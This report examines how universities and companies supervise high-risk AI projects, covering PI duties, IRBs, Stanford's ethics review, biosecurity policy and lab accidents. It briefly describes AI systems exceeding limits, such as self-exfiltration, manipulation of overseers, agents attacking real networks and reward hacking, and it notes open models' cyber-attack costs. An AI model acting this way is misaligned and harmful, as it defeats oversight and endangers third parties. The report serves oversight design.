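# Internal supervision of high-risk AI projects in universities and companies

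## What does supervising an AI project mean, and which projects are high-risk?

Internal supervision of an AI project, or internal oversight, is supervision by people and bodies within the institution building the system. In a university, these include various committees and the principal investigator (PI), the researcher, usually a professor, whom the university and the funder hold responsible for the project. In a company, they are managers, safety teams and committees, and the board of directors. Outsiders such as regulators and hired testers also examine some projects. For most of a project's life, the people best placed to notice a danger and stop the work are employees of the institution, which has an interest in the project's success.

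Most AI projects need little supervision. The ones that need a lot involve high-risk systems, which in this report means AI systems that could cause severe harm through misuse, theft or their own unauthorised actions.

A modern AI system is built around a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are useful, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text first and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using a network, over many steps. Agents and RL both matter to a supervisor because the system takes actions, sometimes while it is still being developed. An agent may mistakenly delete a file or connect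 to somebody else's computer, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are limited to the text it produces.

### One project from proposal to release

A university lab or a company might, for example, propose building an agent that finds security flaws in software so that the owners can fix them. The aim is respectable, but the same skill would also help an attacker. The project would go through roughly the same stages in either place.

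| Stage | What happens | Who can supervise in a university | Who can supervise in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The team picks an aim, a starting model and a budget | PI, department, funder; an ethics committee if people are research subjects | Research managers |
| Training | The agent practises on flawed programs | PI and senior lab members | Research leads, security staff |
| Testing | The team measures what the agent can do | PI, and anyone the PI invites | Safety team or committee; outside evaluators if the company admits them |
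| Internal deployment | Staff use the agent in their own work | PI, computer security office | Managers, safety committee, security staff |
| Release | Outsiders get access to the agent or its weights | PI; reviewers of the paper | Executives, board, outside evaluators |

At the proposal stage there is nothing to test, so supervisors can judge only plans and intentions. Most of a university's formal approvals are over by the time the agent exists and can be tested. At Stanford, for example, a committee advising the provost recommended that every AI system have a clear line of authority, from creation to retirement, and that high-risk systems have contingency plans (Stanford, 2025). Its recommendations on research cover authorship, misconduct, grant proposals, student work and data, but not what a system under construction might become able to do.

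Companies have more supervisors at the testing stage, partly because the large ones have published safety frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The easiest stage to overlook in companies is internal deployment, which Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, defines as making a system available for use within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment can be temporary or permanent, and its uses range from help with legal or personnel work to research on the next generation of AI. It may involve only a change in who has permission to log in, without the date and press announcement that mark a public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, so supervision that started at release would have missed those six months.

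### Three routes to severe harm

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on expert interviews to design safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The dangers she describes do not depend on who runs the project, and she argues that all of them could arise during training or internal deployment.

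One is misuse by people. A criminal, or an employee with access, could ask the flaw-finding agent to look for a way into a hospital's computers. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch how customers use the model, refuse requests and close accounts, but it permanently loses those options if it publishes the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing weights is therefore the only step in the table that no supervisor can reverse.

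Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the institution's monitoring. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that stopping well-resourced thieves, especially states, may be impossible without government help. If that is right, no internal supervisor can rule out theft, but a supervisor can ask before training starts whether the institution is able to protect the model.

The remaining route is unauthorised action by the system itself. Hastings-Woodhouse gives dramatic examples in which a model copies its own weights off the company's hardware, manipulates the people overseeing it, or speeds up AI research until humans can no longer follow. A plainer case is an agent that is told to attack a test network and goes on to attack a real one. This can happen without anything like malice, because reinforcement learning rewards success at a task, and actions outside the permitted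 area may also succeed. Hastings-Woodhouse was describing possibilities in 2025, but in 2026 developers reported real cases of agents exceeding their limits.

To prevent misuse, a supervisor mainly needs to check who gets access; to prevent theft, how the system is secured; and to prevent unauthorised action, how the system is isolated and monitored while it runs. A supervisor who is good at one of these may never have thought about the others.

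### The EU AI Act's "high-risk" list is about something else

The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" for a different category. Its *Annex III* lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains the list in terms of intended use in a "sensitive area". AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028.

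So the Act's category depends on what a system is for, and the sense that matters here depends on what a system can do. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act even if its abilities are modest. An agent that can break into computer networks is not on the list unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. (The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and those come much closer to the present subject.)

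The EU AI Act also excludes much research. Its *Article 2* exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, though the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions. Whether a company's internal deployment counts as entering service is an open question. Pistillo suggests that it arguably does, unless the system is used only for scientific research. A recital adds that all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, which leaves the institution to ensure that it does.

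### Why project size is a poor guide to danger

Supervisors can't simply sort projects by size and worry only about the big ones. The US government tried a version of this in a 2023 executive order, which Hastings-Woodhouse says required companies to notify it before training models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The government reversed the order in January 2025.

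Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show how such a line can separate models of similar ability. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24, little more than 1% as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, Grok 4 scores 147 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference well inside the margin of error. If the 10^26 line had still been in force, it would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but the estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the line.

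Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. A small university group therefore does not need to spend even that 1%. It can start from the finished model, add some RL on a narrow task, connect the result to tools, and have a capable agent on a budget too small for any committee to scrutinize.

The best open-weight models such a group can download are a few months behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay private. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. It was 8 points on the index, similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure on a different index, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi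 K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. Several earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind at launch. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months using data on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

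The lag may grow. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open, because of tighter US rules on renting out chips and American companies' efforts to make it harder to train on their models' outputs. Even a nine-month lag is shorter than most research grants.

Cyber skills are more relevant than general ability to a supervisor of the flaw-finding project, and open models' lag seems somewhat longer there. AISI put it at four to seven months for models it tested in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's own cyber index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models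 made in April 2026.

The costs perhaps matter more than the dates, because they fit within a student's travel budget. A full-length run on AISI's simulated corporate networks, which lack the active defenders of a real one, cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. In a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Aiden Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

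Small groups are limited in practice by hardware. The largest open models need dozens of specialised chips to run properly. Tom's Hardware reports from Mozilla's data that the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A group without access to a cluster or a hosted copy is therefore working with a model more than four months old. Even so, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

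The lag figures also exclude companies' private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier, as Raschka notes. The largest developers encounter each new capability first and have no one else's experience to go by. A developer's size therefore helps predict who will face an unfamiliar danger, but it is a poor guide to who is handling a dangerous system, because a university may now be running last winter's frontier model or something close to it.

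### Five tests of adequate supervision

The five tests below are for judging whether supervision is good enough. They are this reference's own and have no standing in law or industry practice.

- Coverage: does supervision reach the stage where the danger arises? A committee that approves a proposal and never hears of the project again does not cover an agent that starts running code six months later.
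- Information: do the supervisors find out what the system can do, and what it has done, in time to act? A professor who sees only a monthly summary of results will not learn that the agent tried to reach an outside network last Tuesday.
- Competence: can they make sense of what they find out? A board of investors and lawyers may read that a model passed its safety tests without being able to tell whether the tests were hard enough.
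- Independence: can they reach an unwelcome verdict without paying for it? A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is badly placed to conclude that the launch should wait.
- Authority: can they stop the work? A safety team whose only power is to write to the executive who ordered the training run cannot.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project has a counterpart to each of these tests. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, at set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities, so coverage and information would not depend on someone deciding to speak up. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have binding power over decisions such as training a new model, and the team estimating the risks would be separate from the people managing them. One proposal is not much evidence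 that these are the right tests, but it suggests they are not eccentric.

Knowledge of a project and independence from it are hard to combine in one supervisor. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical staff who work directly with a model to learn of a new risk first, but their careers depend on the project going well. Someone distant enough to be independent will usually hear of the risk later and understand it less. In a university lab, the PI often knows the project best, has the most to lose from stopping it and has the clearest authority to stop it.

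## What is a supervising professor responsible for?

Formally, a principal investigator (PI) is responsible for nearly every part of a project. The University of Oklahoma's *Principal Investigator Responsibilities* (2026) makes PIs "ultimately responsible for all aspects of their sponsored projects", meaning projects paid for by an outside funder. UC Santa Cruz gives its PIs primary responsibility for a project's scientific integrity and management, its finances, and compliance with university and funder policies.

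Many of the detailed duties of a principal investigator (PI) at Oklahoma are financial. The PI reviews spending every month, approves payments to partner institutions, certifies how much time people spent on the project and reviews the finances again 90 days before it ends. The list of scientific duties is shorter: the PI must oversee the work, including that of collaborators, keep records, submit reports and publish the results. The PI must also make sure staff have any training the university, the law or the funder requires, and must get approval for research on people, animals, pathogens or recombinant DNA.

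Santa Cruz has a similar list, with more on what to do when something goes wrong. The PI must report unanticipated problems in a study on people to the institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that reviews research on human subjects. The PI must also report serious adverse events in animal experiments.

Neither university's list mentions danger from an AI system, though a few of the duties have some relevance to the flaw-finding agent from the previous section. Oklahoma's PIs must contact the export control office before doing research related to encryption. That rule might cover the agent, but export control is about which technology may go to which foreigners. Security training is more relevant. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, senior people on applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must now have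 completed research-security training within the previous 12 months. UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* adds that institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a security programme that includes cybersecurity and foreign travel. All this might help stop somebody from stealing the agent's weights, but it would do little if the agent got out of its test network.

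Oklahoma also has a catch-all for "other research requiring committee and/or other approvals", but it covers AI work only if some committee already requires approval for it. The guide is also limited to sponsored projects, and a student who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a machine the lab already owns may not have a sponsor.

At these two universities, the PI is responsible for a dangerous AI system only through a general responsibility for all their research, with no specific checks to make and no designated person to notify. Two universities are a small sample, and others may well have rules that address AI.

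### What a professor sees between two meetings

The supervising professor is responsible for the project but usually doesn't run the experiments. Typically, the professor chooses the research question, finds the money and decides what to publish. A doctoral student picks the starting model, writes the code that sets the agent's rewards, gives the agent its tools and starts the run. An engineer, if the lab has one, sets up the accounts and the network. So the most junior people in the project often make the decisions that matter most for safety, such as what the agent can connect to, and they may not think of them as safety decisions.

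A training run can continue for all 168 hours between two weekly meetings. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, it takes about 60,000 actions in that time. RL usually runs many copies in parallel, and a hundred copies would take about six million actions. Nobody reads that many, so the professor sees a few charts and examples that the student selected to show whether the research is working. A chart of rising rewards looks the same whether the agent got better at the intended task or found an unintended way to collect the reward.

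Oklahoma's guide sets a monthly schedule for reviewing spending but none for reviewing the experiment. A PI who wants to look further can get the code, logs and computing bills by asking for them. Software can also send an alert when an agent tries something off limits, but people must define those limits in advance and be available to read the alerts.

### What biology asks of the same professor

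Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer, because an experiment on a virus can also turn out more dangerous than planned. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the current US rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research on a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. A wider category, "potential" gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of these outcomes with a non-trivial likelihood. It can get funding only after extra review.

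Before applying for funding, the PI must decide whether the proposed work falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the PI and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the funder is seriously considering the proposal, the PI and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category, with safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the lab. The PI is also responsible for training and overseeing the lab's staff.

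The duties continue once the work starts. PIs must keep evaluating their research, and if a project drifts into the "potential" category without having been through federal review, the PI should halt it and inform the funder. If the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the PI must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. (The text leaves it unclear whether the 24 hours start when the result appears or when the PI hears about it. In a lab that meets weekly those could be six days apart.)

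Each institution must also have a review committee of at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest in the research they review. The committee checks every approved project at least once a year, and a designated official certifies that applications are accurate. A single federal body reviews potential gain-of-function proposals and may audit up to 25% of PIs' attestations that their work is not dangerous.

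A principal investigator who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research, even without dishonesty, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The institution can face the same penalties. Five years without federal money would close many labs. A law-firm summary on Mondaq also lists possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government pursue people who obtain its money with false statements.

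The policy replaced a 2024 policy on "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that others could turn to harm. It keeps much of the PI's role. The University of Miami's *PI Responsibilities for DURC & PEPP*, written for the 2024 rules, already told PIs to assess their own work throughout, stop if they found a problem and report it. The bigger change is in what PIs must look for. The 2024 rules relied mainly on specified agents and types of experiment, whereas the new ones apply to any biological agent that could produce the listed outcomes. This covers more of the real risk but leaves more to the professor's judgement.

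### The exemption for work on a computer

These prohibitions mostly do not apply to a biologist who builds an AI model. The U.S. Government policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a computer-designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to have a group of agencies monitor developments in AI rather than impose a funding ban.

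There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find that AI helps people more with the digital tasks in dangerous biology than with the physical ones. In one randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The review also found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and validated. If lab work is still the hard part, a rule that applies to lab work takes effect before the project can infect anyone.

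But this works only if the rule covers the people doing the lab work. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Anyone can use such a tool, including labs that take no US federal money, which the policy only encourages to follow similar procedures. The professor who published the tool may never learn how those labs used it.

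The exemption makes even less sense as a model for AI research outside biology. A virus designed on a computer can't hurt anybody without a further physical step, but an agent that breaks into networks does its damage from the computer, so there is no later stage at which a rule could stop it.

### A policy still waiting for its instructions

Federal agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to give institutions guidance on how to carry out the policy. They seem to have missed the deadline. A newsletter by the law firm Jones Day (2026), published that day, describes the policy without mentioning any guidance. On 24 November Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist and was advising institutions to keep monitoring. An agency may have published guidance that Jones Day and Harvard both missed. Another passage in the policy gives departments 180 days, until 16 January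 2027, for their own guidance. Institutions have until the same date to set up their review committees.

In the meantime, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, research already identified as potential gain-of-function work stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements. So biology offers a detailed design for supervising professors, but no evidence yet of how well it works. Nobody knows how many PIs will attest honestly, or how many will recognise a dangerous result.

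### Is there a comparable duty for AI experiments?

The answer appears to be no, at least in the rules described so far. The table compares the policy with the closest duties that the two universities place on a PI building a high-risk AI system.

| Point in the project | PI with possible gain-of-function research | PI building a high-risk AI system at University of Oklahoma or UC Santa Cruz |
|---|---|---|
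| Before applying for money | Attest in writing whether the work meets the definitions | Take general responsibility for the proposal and the project |
| Review by others | Committee of at least five experts, then a federal body | No AI review listed; committees if people, animals or biohazards are involved |
| Danger appears midway | Halt the work and report it, within 24 hours in the most serious case | Ask the funder before changing the scope of work, where the funder requires it |
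| PI fails to notice | Possible loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | No specific penalty listed |

A professor whose agent turns out to be much better at breaking into computers than expected can continue the work, and may be breaking no research rule by telling no one. The Stanford recommendations discussed earlier don't fill this gap, and the EU AI Act exempts much research. A funder could fill it quickly by adding a few lines to its grant conditions, which PIs already have to follow. Some funders may already do so.

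Copying the biology policy for AI would be harder than it looks. A microbiologist can compare a result with seven listed outcomes, but AI has no equivalent list that everyone accepts. Chan and colleagues note that even for biological AI, developers and policymakers have not settled which capabilities are most dangerous. A duty to report danger is of little use if the PI can't tell which results count as dangerous.

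### What happened when laboratory work hurt someone

Universities often describe the PI as accountable, and two chemistry accidents show what that has meant in practice.

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was transferring a chemical that ignites on contact with air when it spilled and caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat, and according to the Daily Bruin (2018) she had burns on over 40% of her body. She died 18 days later. The newspaper also reports that California's workplace safety agency found she had not been properly trained to handle the chemical.

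Prosecutors charged Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the lab, with four felony counts of wilfully violating state health and safety standards. The case was thought to be the first US criminal case over an accident in an academic lab, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison, according to Fox News' *Deal settles prosecution of UCLA chemistry professor in lab fire death*. In June 2014 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if he met certain conditions for five years. He had to do 800 hours of community service, teach chemistry to inner-city students in the summers and pay $10,000 to a burn centre.

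NBC Los Angeles reported that Harran accepted responsibility for conditions in the lab and acknowledged being the supervisor with "direction, management and control" of Sangji. A separate agreement required lab coats around hazardous chemicals and created a $500,000 scholarship in her name. Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran* reports that a judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, nine months early and over the district attorney's objections.

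The case took almost ten years and ended without a conviction, but it shows that "I wasn't in the room" is not a complete defence for a professor. The prosecution depended on existing safety standards for Harran to have violated, and on the victim being an employee whom those standards protected. An AI case might lack both. If a lab's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the victims would not be the lab's employees. There is also no AI counterpart to the rule about lab coats. Other laws might apply, but this one would be hard to apply.

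The second accident happened in January 2010, just over a year after the UCLA fire. A fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University was making an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, and the blast perforated one eye and burned his hands and face, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *TTU Webinar Presentation* (2011). The board is a federal agency that normally investigates chemical accidents in industry.

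The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011) identified systemic deficiencies in accountability and oversight, including those of the PIs and the chemistry department. The board's *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion* page explains that the funding came through a Department of Homeland Security contract with Northeastern University, which had an agreement with Texas Tech. None of the layers of organisation above the student had made sure that anyone properly assessed the danger of an explosion.

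The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Texas Tech and several other universities had modelled their lab safety programmes on a federal workplace standard. That standard dealt mostly with toxic and cancer-causing chemicals, and only a little with things that burn or explode. People at the universities presumably followed these programmes, but the programmes were mainly about a different hazard. A university with an AI project could be in much the same position with its rules on human subjects, pathogens and export control.

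Johnson, in *‘One major incident away’*, reported that some experts wanted stricter discipline in academia, though this might not be appropriate for students. That doubt seems right, because punishing a student teaches others to keep quiet, and the board had found much of the fault higher up.

### How far can a university rely on the professor?

The best argument for relying on the PI is that nobody else understands the work as well. Wain-Hobson, who writes a weekly column on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, welcomes the July policy because it puts responsibility squarely on PIs. He argues that they can anticipate what their experiments will do and that they know more than a funder's programme officer, who is always catching up. If anything, this argument is stronger in AI because open-weight models improve so quickly. The professor can also stop a run the same afternoon, without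 waiting for a committee to meet.

However, a professor can be an expert in a field without being an expert in its dangers. A professor may know a great deal about how agents learn and very little about network security, just as the principal investigators at Texas Tech could be capable chemists without having a good system for assessing explosion hazards. The research-security training that funders now require doesn't provide the missing expertise.

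Principal investigators (PIs) usually need publications, and an agent that is alarmingly good at its task makes a very good paper. They also always need money. The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay "DEI" Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026) describes PIs who have to win the grants that keep their labs going, at a time when only about 13% of NIH applications succeed. That figure is for biomedical research, and AI professors may find money more easily. But anyone with a report due and a renewal to apply for has a reason to treat a strange result as a curiosity and look into it later.

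The university also earns money from grants, so it is not a neutral check on this. Funders pay "indirect costs", a share of the university's general expenses, and UC Santa Cruz makes recovering them part of the PI's job. Wain-Hobson suspects that some institutions used to countersign risky proposals hoping to collect this money.

Students are the most likely to see trouble first, but they are badly placed to report it. A doctoral student may depend on one professor for a salary, a degree and the letters of recommendation that lead to a job. A student who tells that professor that the run should stop may lose months of work, and one who reports the problem to someone above the professor could lose much more. Most professors would want to know about the problem, but a system of supervision also has to work in the labs of those who would not.

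Heavy penalties for the PI can correct some of this, but they also cause problems. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the July policy's boundary between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, while the penalty for getting it wrong is high. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. Wain-Hobson quotes both objections but rejects them rather too quickly. A cautious PI facing a vague rule and a five-year penalty may drop useful work, and a less cautious one may attest that there is nothing to report.

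The policy's audits and its committee without conflicts of interest seem intended for less cautious professors. Even where the rules give the professor primary responsibility, they require others to check the professor's judgment. University AI labs have a supervising professor but, at most universities, apparently few of these checks. The professor should keep the power to stop a run, since nobody else can use it as quickly. Someone who doesn't need the resulting paper should decide whether it is safe to restart, and students need a way to reach that person without asking the professor first.

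## What do university committees review, and what do they leave out?

Universities already have committees that can delay a professor's research. The best known is the institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects. In the US, researchers whose work needs IRB approval can't start collecting data until they have it. But the law limits what IRBs review, and building a dangerous AI system usually falls outside those limits, so an IRB probably wouldn't review the flaw-finding agent.

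### How an IRB decides whether a study needs review

US boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. Its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board asks up to four questions about a project.

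1. Is it research? The rule means a systematic investigation that aims to produce general knowledge. The agent project qualifies.
2. Does it have a human subject? Stanford University's *Human Subject* gives the legal definition: a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses.
3. Is it exempt? Some studies have human subjects but carry so little risk that most of the rule does not apply to them. The text published by HHS (2018), the US health department, has a section on these, which covers many anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research and some work with existing data.
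4. Does the plan meet the criteria for approval? The board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that people will give informed consent unless the board waives it.

The agent project is excluded from review at the second question because the agent practises on flawed programs, and the researchers learn about the agent, not about any living person. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that IRBs such as Stanford's don't count a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm, so most AI research never reaches an IRB.

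Suppose a lab recruits 20 programmers to try out an AI agent. If the lab studies how they use it, they are human subjects, and the institutional review board (IRB) can ask how the lab will get their consent and protect their data. The board still won't ask what happens if a criminal gets hold of the agent. The Chicago School, a US university, reproduces the instruction that boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research, such as effects on public policy. There is presumably a good reason for this, since otherwise a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the policies that might follow.

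### The Minnesota "hypocrite commits" study

The second question is hard to apply to software, as a study at the University of Minnesota shows. Researchers there tested whether someone could sneak security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. They sent its maintainers "hypocrite commits", code changes that look like helpful fixes but introduce a flaw. The researchers said they stepped in before anyone merged the bad code.

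The researchers had not asked for IRB approval beforehand because they did not think of the study as research on people. The university's IRB later considered the study and agreed. The Linux developers disagreed when the study drew wide attention in April 2021. A leading Linux maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

The board's finding is questionable. The researchers interacted with the maintainers and observed whether they fell for the trick, which sounds a lot like obtaining information about people through interaction. Even if the board had decided the other way, its job would have been to protect a few maintainers from deception and wasted time. The far larger number of people whose computers run Linux would still not have counted as research subjects.

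### People who are not in the study

SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting human subjects, uses "non-subjects" for living people whom a study puts at risk without making them participants. Examples in its 2022 paper, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, include the sexual partner of someone in a vaccine trial and visitors to a building that is testing recycled wastewater.

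SACHRP found that the federal rules barely address such people. The rules require researchers to report unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others" and include provisions on pregnancy, but otherwise leave the matter open. Many IRBs consider these risks anyway. In nonbinding advice, the committee recommended that all IRBs do so when the risk is more than minimal, while keeping the responsibility limited and relying on more expert bodies where an institution has them.

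SACHRP's advice would help a little in the study with the 20 programmers, because an IRB that followed it could ask whether the agent might attack someone else's computer while the study runs. It would not help with the same agent before the programmers arrived, because the advice is about how IRBs should review research that already has human subjects.

SACHRP also acknowledged that research on data from unidentifiable people can harm groups and communities without ever coming before a board. It made sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, responsible for preventing such harm. Each can easily assume that another is doing so.

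### What universities have added for AI

Some universities have started to write rules for AI. On 29 August 2025, the University of Washington issued IRB guidance for studies led by its medical school that enrol the university's patients or use its medical data. Researchers must complete an extra AI form, and the board now reviews some work on de-identified data that it would not have reviewed before, because AI may be able to work out whose data it is.

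The board now reviews AI development one stage at a time. In the discovery stage, researchers explore algorithms, usually on old data. In the translation stage, they test performance and look for risks. Neither stage is allowed to affect anyone's care. A tested system enters a clinical study, where it could influence treatment, only in the deployment stage. Researchers must submit a new application or a modification for each new stage, and the office that runs the reviews will generally consult AI experts on the second and third stages.

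This covers much more than a single approval at the proposal stage. A committee could likewise review the flaw-finding agent three times, before training, before it gets a network connection and before release.

The stages in the University of Washington's guidance get riskier in an order that suits medical software. A program that predicts sepsis can't hurt a patient while it is only reading old records, so the early stages usually get a quicker "expedited" review. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, may take thousands of actions during what this guidance would call discovery. The guidance also concentrates on inaccuracy, bias, privacy and whether people can understand the system's outputs. Those are the right concerns for a hospital, but a very accurate and unbiased agent for breaking into computers would raise few of them.

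The University of California has a broader guide, but version 1.1 covers only administrative uses of AI, not research or teaching. The university's general principles for responsible AI still apply to those. In the guide, the UC AI Council, which advises on AI across the university's campuses, lists 13 risks for staff to consider when they buy, build or deploy an AI system. It recommends testing in simulation, monitoring in real time, limiting what a system can access and being able to shut down a misbehaving one quickly. Any of these measures would be useful to someone supervising an agent.

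The guide contains a detailed risk assessment for an admissions office that wants software to help sort applications, but no requirements for a computer science department, even one that is training an agent to find security flaws.

### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford has tried to review the danger to society directly. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which doesn't release the money until researchers complete the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, tied it to funding because most AI researchers don't need an IRB's approval but nearly all of them want grants.

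Applicants write a statement, usually about a page long for a small grant. They first describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. Stanford added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

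HAI judges the proposals on their merits and sends the ones it would like to fund to a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, which the researchers receive without the panellists' names. The whole panel discusses the most worrying projects. Some teams then have to reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or recommends against funding, though HAI makes the final decision.

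One project in the first year involved a device for sensing stress at work. The team recognised that an oppressive employer could use it for surveillance but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specifics. After a meeting, the team explained how it would protect the study's data but did not address what companies might later do with the technology. The team eventually agreed to describe the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as proportionate to the risk. The change probably improved the project, but describing the protections in papers won't stop many employers from using the device for surveillance.

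A later case involved a risk of more severe harm. Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission to the National Science Foundation, describes a team that wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel, which began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The process worked about as well as anyone could hope, but it depended on the researchers being willing to seek more advice.

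### Did the review change anything?

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

For the evaluation, they surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Interviewers from outside the ESR's faculty and the funding programme also spoke to 16 people from 15 projects. In the survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Everyone was willing to go through it again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without a further exchange would do so only if they had to.

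The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Four people could point to a specific change in their research, and two of them described significant changes. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another six expected the review to shape work that had barely started. One researcher said the panel's comments might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data, which is a good reason to hold the review early.

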